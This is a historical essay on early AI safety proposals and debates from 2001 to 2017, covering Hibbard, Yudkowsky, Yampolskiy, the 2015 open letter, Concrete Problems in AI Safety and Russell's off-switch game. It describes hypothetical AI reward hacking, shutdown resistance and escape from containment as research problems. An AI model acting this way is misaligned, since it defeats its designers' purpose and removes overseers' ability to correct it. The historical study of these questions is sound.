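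He proposed to build this in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the recogniser permanently into a more capable machine to generate its rewards. That machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and count the prediction towards its reward. Developers of language models later adopted a similar two-stage method, using human ratings of the model's answers instead of expressions of happiness or unhappiness.

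Hibbard saw that it could be dangerous to have a machine maximise a single number, such as average happiness. If nine people rate their happiness at 8 and a tenth at 2, the average is 7.4, and the machine could raise it to 8 by killing the tenth person. In his 2005 paper *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, he proposed to keep counting people after death at the lowest possible score. If that score is 0, the killing lowers the average to 7.2. He also wanted machines to give priority to the least happy people, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls, and to value long-term satisfaction with life over immediate pleasure.

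Hibbard did not expect the owners of such machines to adopt these values voluntarily. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the most dangerous systems would run on computers costing billions of dollars and would have the values of whoever paid for them, which would be profit for a company and power for a government. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle Friendliness well, and that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard replied that researchers work for hire or sell their results, so their good intentions alone would not determine the systems' values.

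He proposed a public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, strong enough to make governments regulate the motives of intelligent machines. He thought people would want wealth without work and so would refuse to ban the machines, but would accept safety rules as they do for cars and household chemicals. Governments would also fund research so that lawful projects could outcompete illegal ones, and treaties would extend the rules to other countries.

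### A draft regulation

Yudkowsky responded by asking for one specific regulation, in enforceable detail, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. On 29 May 2003, Hibbard posted a draft to the SL4 mailing list in a message titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

The draft would require any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train the part that recognises happiness. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10<sup>15</sup>, about 25 times the speed of a large supercomputer he cited. Weather models would mostly be exempt because they don't learn, and the owners of other harmless systems could apply for an exemption and submit to inspection.

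He described a strict way and a milder way to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and the police would cultivate informers. In the milder version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that their projects complied with the rule. An international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would coordinate the work between countries.

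Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that some events would defeat the scheme, such as somebody achieving human-level intelligence with 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, one ten-thousandth of his threshold. The draft still meets much of Yudkowsky's challenge, because inspectors can count chips and visit computing centres. Checking that a machine's reward measures happiness would be much harder, and Yudkowsky attacked the draft on this point.

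### The dispute over smiling faces

Yudkowsky objected that a drug could satisfy the rule, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. He also distrusted the legislators, because he thought Congress could not understand how little it knew. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's own design. Hibbard answered on 30 May that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that links happiness to family, friends, food, freedom and useful work. He compared it to a baby, which begins with simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother as a person. He thought prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe only by making it unintelligent.

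Hibbard and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his Oxford chapter, which warned that Hibbard's 2001 design might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard complained on 5 June that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with the army's failed neural network for detecting tanks, had assumed an incompetent version of it and had ignored his later work. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) made the second complaint more sharply, objecting that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a human face.

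Yudkowsky replied on 6 June, in a message titled *Re: Two draft papers: AI and existential risk; heuristics and biases*, that the machine would not be making a mistake by its own standards. It would be doing what its training had led it to do. That training had not included tiny artificial smiles because nothing could make them at the time. By the time the machine could make them, its programmers' frowns would count for very little against so many smiles.

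In his message of 15 June, Hibbard quotes Yudkowsky's fullest explanation, which distinguishes between telling two things apart and classifying them correctly. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that learns from three human smiles, labeled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled as bad ones. It later encounters new human smiles and tiny smiley faces. At least two rules fit all the training examples.

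| What the machine sees | Label in training | Rule A: a smiling person | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | Good | Good | Good |
| 12 animals and vehicles | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 2 new human smiles | None | Good | Good |
| 3 tiny smiley faces | None | Bad | Good |

A very intelligent machine can easily distinguish a smiley face from a person. But if it has learned rule B, the difference is irrelevant under that rule, and more computing power will not change that. The information that people meant rule A has to come from a source other than the new pictures.

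Hibbard answered that people could supply it. In a 2004 paper he had already replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. One part of the machine learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another part learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first part recognises. Since people agree almost unanimously that a smiley face is not a human being, Hibbard expected the machine to learn this too. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because a machine rewarded for agreement might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!".

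On the main point, Yudkowsky had the better argument. A machine can have an exact model of what people mean by happiness while its reward depends on something else. Hibbard's revised design is also circular, since the machine learns who counts as a person from those it already recognises as people, and an early error could reinforce itself. But Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had given examples of failure and no general proof that machines trained by reward must fail. Hibbard claimed only that his newer design was more likely to be friendly, and he thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever. On 7 June he withdrew the 2001 idea of a fixed recogniser and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the 2004 version instead.

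Yudkowsky declined, because the older passage was easier for outsiders to understand, but he offered a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply. He said that his editors wanted him to quote named people, and that he had chosen Hibbard because the passage came from "a peer-reviewed AI journal". Hibbard had called the piece a column, and it appeared in a graphics magazine. Yudkowsky quoted the passage again in a later post, *Magical Categories*, and denied there that he was attacking a straw man.

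Yudkowsky remarked that Hibbard seemed to regard Friendly AI as a fairly easy theoretical problem whose main difficulty was political. A law requiring Hibbard's design would protect everyone if Hibbard was right about the theory, but if Yudkowsky was right, it would force every laboratory to build the same fatal machine.

### The paper that AAAI's symposium turned down

Hibbard submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* to the 2005 symposium that the Andersons co-chaired. What is known of the outcome comes from his own documents, which give only his side. He wrote in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that the organisers rejected the paper after poor reviewing but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. He also published one review, with his answers inserted, as *Comments 1 rebuttal*.

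The reviewer thought Hibbard's background sections on mind and ethics contained many errors and oversimplifications, and that the rest made too many false or questionable claims. The reviewer considered it surely false that intelligence is "the ultimate source of power in the world", and doubted Hibbard's claims that there is a long-term trend towards equality and that people have roughly equal intelligence. Hibbard replied that the reviewer had not named a single error in the background sections. He said that slavery and monarchy had given way in most places, and that the differences between people are small compared with the difference between people and future machines. His defence of the claim about power was weaker, since it depended on crediting intelligence with weapons, organisation and persuasion.

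The reviewer asked why intelligent machines would value everyone's happiness. Hibbard answered that he had said they should, and that designers have a duty to make them do so. This matches the paper, although one sentence says the machines "will" value it. The reviewer also saw a near-contradiction in machines taking part in society while existing to serve people. Hibbard disagreed, because he had never said they would take part as equals.

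Hibbard had written that a political process must ultimately settle machines' values, and the reviewer objected that few ethicists would settle a moral question by taking a vote. Hibbard answered that in a democracy people do settle high-stakes moral questions politically, and ethicists help to inform them. They were discussing different questions, because a vote can give a government the authority to impose a rule on people who disagree without showing that the rule is morally right. Susan Anderson, one of the symposium's chairs, later accepted a public vote on how driverless cars should behave in a crash, which is close to Hibbard's position.

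The reviewer's second political objection was to Hibbard's claim of a broad consensus for regulating dangerous machines such as automatic weapons. The reviewer told him to try that claim on the National Rifle Association. Hibbard replied that the United States does regulate automatic weapons strictly, and suggested that the reviewer was thinking of semi-automatic ones. He added that gun control was a good example of an ethical issue that people settle politically.

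After the symposium he criticised the papers it had accepted. He wrote that every paper on implementing ethics used logic, except Guarini's, which used a neural network, and that none considered ethics in terms of what a learning machine is rewarded for. He overlooked the proposal to guide robots by web statistics, but his description fits most of the programme. He also criticised the lack of any serious discussion of practical consequences such as mass unemployment. He said the organisers had rejected at least one other paper on such matters, by a well-known writer on AI ethics whom he didn't name.

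### McGinnis and public grants

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed a milder role for government in "Accelerating AI", a 2010 essay in the university's law review. He wanted the United States to fund research on Friendly AI and to avoid prohibiting or heavily regulating AI.

He preferred funding mainly for reasons of national security. Military strength increasingly depends on computing, so a country that held back its own AI research would give an advantage to hostile governments, which would not follow its example. He also doubted that officials could write useful rules for a fast-changing technical field. Grants avoid both problems because they give researchers in a leading country a reason to work on safe designs without requiring anyone to define a safe design in law.

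McGinnis's model was the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would review proposals and choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. He thought such panels could judge technical questions better than a regulator could.

He considered the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown, since machines need not share human malevolence, and he expected AI to help societies foresee the effects of other new technologies. His case therefore did not depend on disaster being likely, and a member of the AAAI panel could have accepted it. Yudkowsky would have found this view too reassuring, because he feared that machines indifferent to people could harm them without malice.

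In medicine, the National Institutes of Health fund research, but a separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a company may sell a drug. McGinnis wanted an equivalent of the NIH for AI but not of the FDA, so a company that ignored the funded research could still release an unsafe machine. The panels would also have needed reviewers who understood the problem, but in 2010 there were few outside the groups applying for the money, and most established AI researchers were sceptical of the premise.

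### Safety as a property of the product

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville with a background in security, treated AI safety as an engineering problem. He presented *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011 and published it in 2013. In it, he called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions and proposed a new science of safety engineering. He also challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe, even while they improved themselves.

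In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, he contrasted machine ethics with safety engineering. He saw machine ethics as an attempt to build an artificial ethicist that judges people, sometimes deciding whether they live or die. Once people gave a machine that power, they could not take it back, and they could not punish the machine for a bad decision. A safety engineer treats the machine as a product and checks whether it strictly follows a formal specification. He gave the example of a military drone, which has to decide which people deserve to die if it chooses whom to shoot. If it only finds possible targets, a human operator makes that decision.

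Yampolskiy was a little unfair to machine ethics. He attacked what Moor called full ethical agents, but the Andersons did not want to build these, and their EthEl system left the serious decisions to a doctor. The title of his paper calls machine ethics "a wrong approach", which suggests a deeper disagreement than these programs justify.

In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a companion paper from the same conference, Yampolskiy (2012) explained why he distrusted broad goals. A machine told to make all people happy could have surgeons fix permanent smiles on their faces. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument against Hibbard, yet Yampolskiy listed Hibbard's loving machines among the proposed solutions.

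### From proofs of safety to lasting values

Yampolskiy soon revised his position with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, their expanded version of the Thessaloniki paper for the philosophy journal *Topoi*, kept the objection to machines as moral agents but also rejected attempts to make advanced AI safe by constraining its behaviour. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines to have human-friendly values and provably keep them while improving themselves. They called for machines that were "inherently stable and safe", rather than "inherently safe and law abiding" as in the earlier paper.

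Yampolskiy and Fox dropped the reference to law because they thought legal constraints would fail once machines became far more powerful than people. Such a machine could escape detection, resist punishment and do without anything people offered in return. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should care less about robots' values than about whether robots respect the law, since people can trade peacefully with partners who want quite different things. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted this only while machines are about as capable as people. They regarded isolating a machine from the outside world as at best a temporary protection, since a sufficiently intelligent one might find a way out. They therefore concluded that the machine had to want the right things from the start.

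Making sure a machine keeps the right values is a separate problem. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted safety to survive thousands of rounds of redesign. If each round had a 99.9% chance of preserving the machine's values, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, which explains why Yampolskiy and Fox asked for proof. They found some hope in Omohundro's point that a machine would protect its own goals, much as Mohandas Gandhi, who did not want to kill people, would have refused a pill that made him want to.

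Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle to such proofs. Before a machine approves a successor, it has to establish that whatever the successor proves about safety is true. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the machine has to establish this about its own reasoning too, and the theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. Yampolskiy and Fox added that a single bug would invalidate any guarantee and that larger systems contain more bugs. They presented the whole problem as a grand challenge and did not claim to have solved it.

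In "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed controls on research until someone solved the problem of making AGI safe. They compared dangerous AI projects with medical experiments on people, which universities submit to review boards, and with the research that biologists restricted at Asilomar. A board of AI experts with ethical training would decide whether a project was narrow, like spellchecking or sorting mail, or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects could go ahead, while the others would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox considered AGI research unethical without careful safety design in advance.

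The AAAI panel had also admired the meeting at Asilomar but saw no need for a moratorium. Yampolskiy and Fox drew the opposite lesson from it, and their engineering argument led them to propose something close to regulation. The boards they proposed would have had a difficult job, because researchers often cannot tell in advance whether a method for one task will turn out to be general. To be safe, a board would have had to restrict a good deal of ordinary work.

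### Who decides what counts as safe

In the 2013 interview, Muehlhauser accepted safety engineering for the limited systems of the day but doubted that it would be enough for fully autonomous machines with general intelligence, because their goals would have to match people's. His reason also counts against the idea that safety lets engineers avoid ethics. A specification has to define which outcomes are unacceptable, and people disagree about many of them. If the care robot must not let a patient come to harm, for example, whoever wrote its specification has already settled the dilemma over refused medicine. Even the drone that only proposes targets needs a definition of a target.

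Other branches of engineering face the same difficulty in a milder form. Engineers can agree that a bridge must not fall down and leave politicians to argue about where to build it. Designers of a machine with a narrow task may need only a short list of agreed harms. The more the machine can do, the longer the list becomes and the more of its items are disputed. Yampolskiy and Fox had moved towards Muehlhauser's view by making values the centre of their design. They insisted that no single person's or culture's morality could serve for everyone but gave no procedure for choosing values, whereas Hibbard wanted elected governments to decide.

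By then, Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could meet the standard he had set. He told Muehlhauser that human values are inconsistent and change over time, that no proof could cover a machine that keeps learning, and that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and should not be built. He did not expect the world to listen, and he thought forcing it to give up the technology would be neither practical nor desirable. When Muehlhauser asked whether this left any winning option, Yampolskiy said he saw none that was permanent and completely safe.

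### How each form was received

Neither form had won much support from AI researchers by 2013.

| Proposal | Where it appeared | Backing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard: regulate machines' motives | A graphics magazine, an academic press, an AAAI symposium (2004) and a small online journal | A university post in another field | Yudkowsky attacked the design, and Yampolskiy cited it |
| McGinnis: public grants for Friendly AI | A law review | A law professorship | No known grant programme before 2014 |
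| Yampolskiy: provably safe machines | A conference on the philosophy of AI | A post in computer science, and advance orders for a book | Muehlhauser called it insufficient for general intelligence |
| Yampolskiy and Fox: lasting human-friendly values | A philosophy journal | Fox's link with the Singularity Institute | Agreement in substance with the institute's own programme |

Hibbard was able to publish his work. The publication list of his SSEC Machine Intelligence Project at Wisconsin includes the column, a 2002 book with Kluwer, two conference papers and a 2008 article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The article, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, returned to the social questions that the symposium had turned down.

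People who took superintelligence seriously gave little attention to Hibbard's politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, written in December 2005, he credited Yudkowsky's newer theory with removing some undefined terms but argued that it still discounted politics. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, a message of May 2006, he complained that the first summit had no speaker in favour of government regulation and suggested James Hughes. The institute later became more willing to debate with him. Muehlhauser published the *Muehlhauser–Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* in 2012 and afterwards interviewed Hibbard about his self-published book on ethical AI.

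Yampolskiy's version had better access to academic philosophy, and the institute was an obvious ally. But Yampolskiy and Fox still asked their readers to start specialised journals and conferences, which suggests the existing ones did not meet the need. They thought AI safety had slowly begun to appear in mainstream AI publications, perhaps because the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had campaigned for it. Yampolskiy also wanted to reach the general public. He raised money for his book from its future readers, who could each pay $64 to become an editor.

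Hibbard's submissions to two AAAI symposia are only weak evidence that engineering was the more acceptable framing. In 2004 one symposium published his short paper on reinforcement learning, which contained his design for machines that value happiness. A year later he submitted a similar design to the other, together with a call for a political movement, and the organisers rejected it. The two symposia had different organisers and subjects, and the second paper made many more claims that a reviewer could dispute. Most of the objections in the surviving review did not concern regulation, and the organisers' own reasons are unknown.

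The later proposals are also hard to compare. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote for philosophers ten years after Hibbard's column, when Chalmers had already made the subject more familiar to them. McGinnis wrote for lawyers, so AI researchers may not have responded simply because they didn't read him. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed both an engineering standard and review boards that could recommend a ban, so a reader who disliked their paper could have been objecting to either.

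## How safety research won mainstream backing, 2014–2017

### The book and the private conference

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose neural networks learned to play video games, for about $500 million. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post collecting researchers' statements on the subject, one of the founders' conditions was that Google set up an ethics board for AI. A leading AI laboratory was now run by people who worried about how powerful a superintelligent machine would be. One of the three founders, Shane Legg, had ended his doctoral thesis by writing that such a machine would come close to absolute power.

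In May 2014, Russell joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in a newspaper article warning that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In July, Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which developed the arguments that Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had made in shorter or less accessible texts. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview for donors, repeats one of Bostrom's scenarios. In it, a machine with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

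Russell explained the mechanism that November in a comment for the online magazine Edge, and the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced the comment. When a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values because it loses nothing by doing so. For example, a heating controller whose only objective is to minimise fuel use will leave the rooms as cold as the weather outside. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is hostile or conscious, and a researcher who works on optimisation would recognise the problem.

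The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before, held the decisive meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. Its aim, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to find research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody repeat a speaker's words without permission. They also kept the meeting secret until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post that names Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich and all three DeepMind founders among the participants. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes a biography of Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute on how to give a machine human values, which are only partly defined. AAAI's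 panel six years earlier had included nobody from Bostrom's institute.

An open letter followed within days. Russell told Quanta Magazine that spring that he had drafted it and was the first to sign (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015). The signatories called for more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and added, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

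Later that month, AAAI's annual conference in Austin, Texas, included a workshop on AI and ethics. Tegmark contributed a paper on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky and three co-authors contributed the study of shutdown buttons that Burden describes. The Singularity Institute's successor was now presenting technical work at a meeting of the field's main American society, though a workshop is less selective than the main conference.

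### Ten million dollars

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter. On 15 January he announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he was giving the money because he agreed with them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) reports that most of it would pay for technical research and the rest for subjects such as economics, law and ethics.

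The institute soon asked for proposals, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March, and in July the institute chose 37 projects. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, these included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control, and a further $1.5 million would fund a research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre's grant, about £1 million, as shared between the Future of Humanity Institute and its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

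Open Philanthropy added its own money. Three years earlier Karnofsky, who helped run it, had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors, partly because it had few impressive endorsements from experts. GiveWell acknowledged in 2015 that mainstream computer scientists had paid the danger little attention before the open letter, and said its staff had set out to learn why. They asked senior computer scientists for good arguments against preparing for the danger and found most of the objections unconvincing.

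However, GiveWell was unsure what the signatories had endorsed. If they had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without considering the question, the people best placed to examine it were not doing so, which was also a reason to fund research. This reasoning may justify a grant, but it treats the letter as grounds for concern whatever the signatories thought, so it can't be used to judge how many of them Bostrom or Russell had persuaded.

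### Four questions about any machine

The letter referred readers to a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Each category covers an ordinary engineering problem and a harder version of it that applies to very capable AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark circulated the document with the letter in January 2015, and AAAI published it in *AI Magazine* that year.

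| Heading | Question | Ordinary example | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | A mathematical proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification | Proof that a machine stays safe while it repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again | A machine that takes control of its own reward signal |
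| Security | Can an outsider manipulate it? | Machine learning that detects intruders in a computer network | A "container" for a machine that may attack from the inside |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | A safe handover from a self-driving car to its driver | A machine that doesn't resist when people switch it off |

Russell and colleagues explained the difference between verification and validity using the general form of a safety proof, which shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the machine's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Engineers might prove that a care robot gives only prescribed medicines as long as the patient's record is up to date. If the record is out of date, the proof no longer applies. It also doesn't protect a patient whose robot hides prescribed pills in her food, because the requirement left out something that matters. Nobody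 can prove that a requirement is the right one, since words such as "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

Most of the harder versions came from the Friendly AI literature. Yampolskiy and Fox had used Löb's theorem to describe the difficulty of verifying a machine that rewrites itself, and Omohundro had described a chess robot that resists being switched off. Russell and colleagues cited Bostrom, Omohundro and several of MIRI's technical reports, and thanked both Hibbard and Muehlhauser for comments. They also quoted Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning that society would reject agents nobody could make safe. But they put the near-term problems first, and asked readers to accept only that the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks was not negligible. They compared preparing for that possibility to insuring a house against fire without expecting one.

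The agenda was broad enough that a specialist in program verification could sign the letter and apply for a grant for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. This brought in many supporters but made their support harder to interpret. GiveWell also said that the agenda was open to several interpretations. Some critics nonetheless called it "anti-AI", which its authors had to deny.

### The robot that cleans offices

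In June 2016, machine-learning researchers took the near-term half further in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They worked at Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, a laboratory that had opened six months earlier. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, were also scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. The paper considered accidents, meaning harm that occurs because a system does something its designers did not intend. It used an office-cleaning robot as its example throughout and sorted the robot's possible accidents into five problems.

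Two of the problems arise from a badly chosen objective. If the designers reward the robot only for cleaning quickly, it may cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase in its path. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera or cover the mess. This is reward hacking, in which a machine finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score.

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a system to pursue an objective that is correct but impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone. Because people can't answer a question about every object, the robot has to learn the difference from occasional advice.

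In the remaining two problems, the objective is right but the robot learns or applies the wrong lesson. Safe exploration means trying new methods without causing a disaster. For example, a robot may experiment with mopping but should never push a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means behaving sensibly in places unlike those where the robot trained, such as a factory, where habits learned in an office may be dangerous.

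Amodei and colleagues showed how a simple remedy can go wrong. If the designers penalised the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, it would protect the vase, but it would also try to stop people from moving their chairs. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then not be penalised when people moved their chairs, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box, because letting go could be very harmful.

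Another remedy is to penalise influence. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is roughly the number of bits of control an agent has over its future. An agent with one button, which it can press or leave alone, has at most one bit. Yet that button might cut off electricity to a million homes, so empowerment can be tiny when the potential harm is enormous. Penalising empowerment could also lead the robot to smash the vase now, to remove its option of smashing it later.

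Researchers could work on such problems with the reward functions, training data and simulated rooms they already used. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem, and an experiment can show that an idea is wrong long before anyone can test a prediction about superintelligence in 2060. They thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it imprecise. Google announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which more bluntly dismissed most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and called the five problems minor issues at the time.

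The authors still expected the problems to grow as machines became more autonomous and people used them for more important tasks. Researchers could therefore study the cleaning robot as practice for later machines if they shared Bostrom's fears, or for its own sake if they thought those fears absurd. This framing left some things out, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five definitions with real cases and looks for aspects of the harm that current frameworks do not address adequately.

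### Uncertain robots at Berkeley

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. This established safety research in one of the strongest computer science departments in the world. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk, Russell (2017) described the centre's aim as redirecting AI research in general towards systems that people can prove to be beneficial. He proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them mainly from people's behaviour.

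The uncertainty is meant to keep a robot from disabling its off-switch. Suppose a robot is considering a plan that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the owner allows a good plan but switches the robot off to stop a bad one, the expected value is 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, whereas a robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting.

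Russell presented the general result as a theorem, assuming that people press the switch only when that leads to a better outcome. With the same invented figures, if the owner decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 40%, the robot does better by ignoring its owner. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had the same structure and weakness. Russell's group had turned this kind of idea into a small mathematical game that other researchers could analyse and extend.

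The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at the Asilomar grounds where AAAI's panel had met. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls it a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. The participants produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. Several concerned ordinary matters such as privacy and shared prosperity. Others dealt with what the 2009 panel had doubted. In these, the participants urged people to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and put strict controls on systems that improve themselves recursively.

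More than a thousand AI researchers later signed the principles, which were much more explicit about existential risk than the 2015 letter. A signature was therefore better evidence of agreement on that point. But the principles were not binding, and the institute had chosen whom to invite.

### Fusion reactors and bridges

Russell wanted AI researchers to regard safety as part of their own subject, and his favourite comparison was with nuclear fusion. Fusion researchers treat containment, holding the extremely hot fuel in place, as one of their main problems rather than leaving it to a separate group of ethicists. Russell expected control and safety to become just as central to AI. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, used the same example and observed that people call containment common sense, not "nuclear ethics".

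The comparison with fusion makes the duty seem natural, but fusion researchers have to solve containment before they can produce useful power, because the reaction stops when containment fails. An AI system with a slightly wrong objective may work well and earn money for years, so its makers have a weaker reason to look for the fault. Russell partly acknowledged this by appealing to their commercial interest. He told Quanta Magazine that people would stop buying domestic robots after only one or two cases of a robot cooking the family cat, which gives companies a good reason to fix failures that customers can see.

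Russell also compared AI researchers with civil engineers, who say they design bridges without adding "that don't fall down", because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. He asked whether AI researchers could come to define their work in the same way. If they did, AI safety would no longer be a separate research area.

GiveWell used bridges to make nearly the opposite point. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because it does a limited job in a limited range of conditions and they understand its materials well. Nobody knew how to do this for a capable machine that acts in many different settings. Russell's comparison is about the profession's duty to the public, and it can be right even if the profession doesn't yet know how to fulfill that duty. But it makes the task seem more familiar than it was.

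Both comparisons put the engineering form of the public-safety argument in terms that scientists respect. Russell combined them with a reassurance about the regulatory form, writing in his 2014 Edge comment that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he considered infeasible and misdirected. He thought the right response was to change the field's own goals.

### Friendly, beneficial, aligned

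The name changed gradually, and no person or meeting decided on the change. Yampolskiy had used "artificial intelligence safety engineering" in 2011. MIRI called its 2014 technical agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In January 2015 several names were in use. The open letter used "robust and beneficial", Musk spoke of "AI safety", and Tegmark titled his workshop paper "Friendly Artificial Intelligence". Selman recommended "Friendly AI by design" in his slides and attributed the idea to Russell.

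Russell preferred the term "value alignment", and his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015 explains why. AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, had always taken the objective as given and tried to maximise it. If the results were terrible, they could blame the objective rather than the machine. Russell pointed out that nobody accepts this excuse from a person. He argued that an intelligent machine should be able to learn what is desirable as well as what is true, so that its objective matches human values. A mismatch between the two would then be a fault in the AI and a proper subject for AI research.

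"Alignment" describes a relation between a machine's objective and somebody's values, whereas "friendly" suggests a temperament. Yudkowsky had spent years warning people not to picture machines as kind or cruel, so the new word suited his argument better than his own term, "friendly", did. Because a machine can be aligned with a single owner, a company could also study alignment without claiming to know what is good for everyone.

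The term "AI safety" came to machine learning from public debate. Amodei and colleagues used it in the title of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and explained in the text that public discussions often used it for reducing the risk of accidents. They narrowed the term to a meaning they could test, which made it acceptable to other machine learning researchers but started the dispute over its scope.

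### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, a former member of AAAI's panel, had led deep-learning projects at Google before joining the Chinese company Baidu. In March 2015 he gave the sceptics their best-known argument, saying that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might one day be a terrible problem there, he said, but nobody had landed on the planet, so he saw no productive way to work on it yet.

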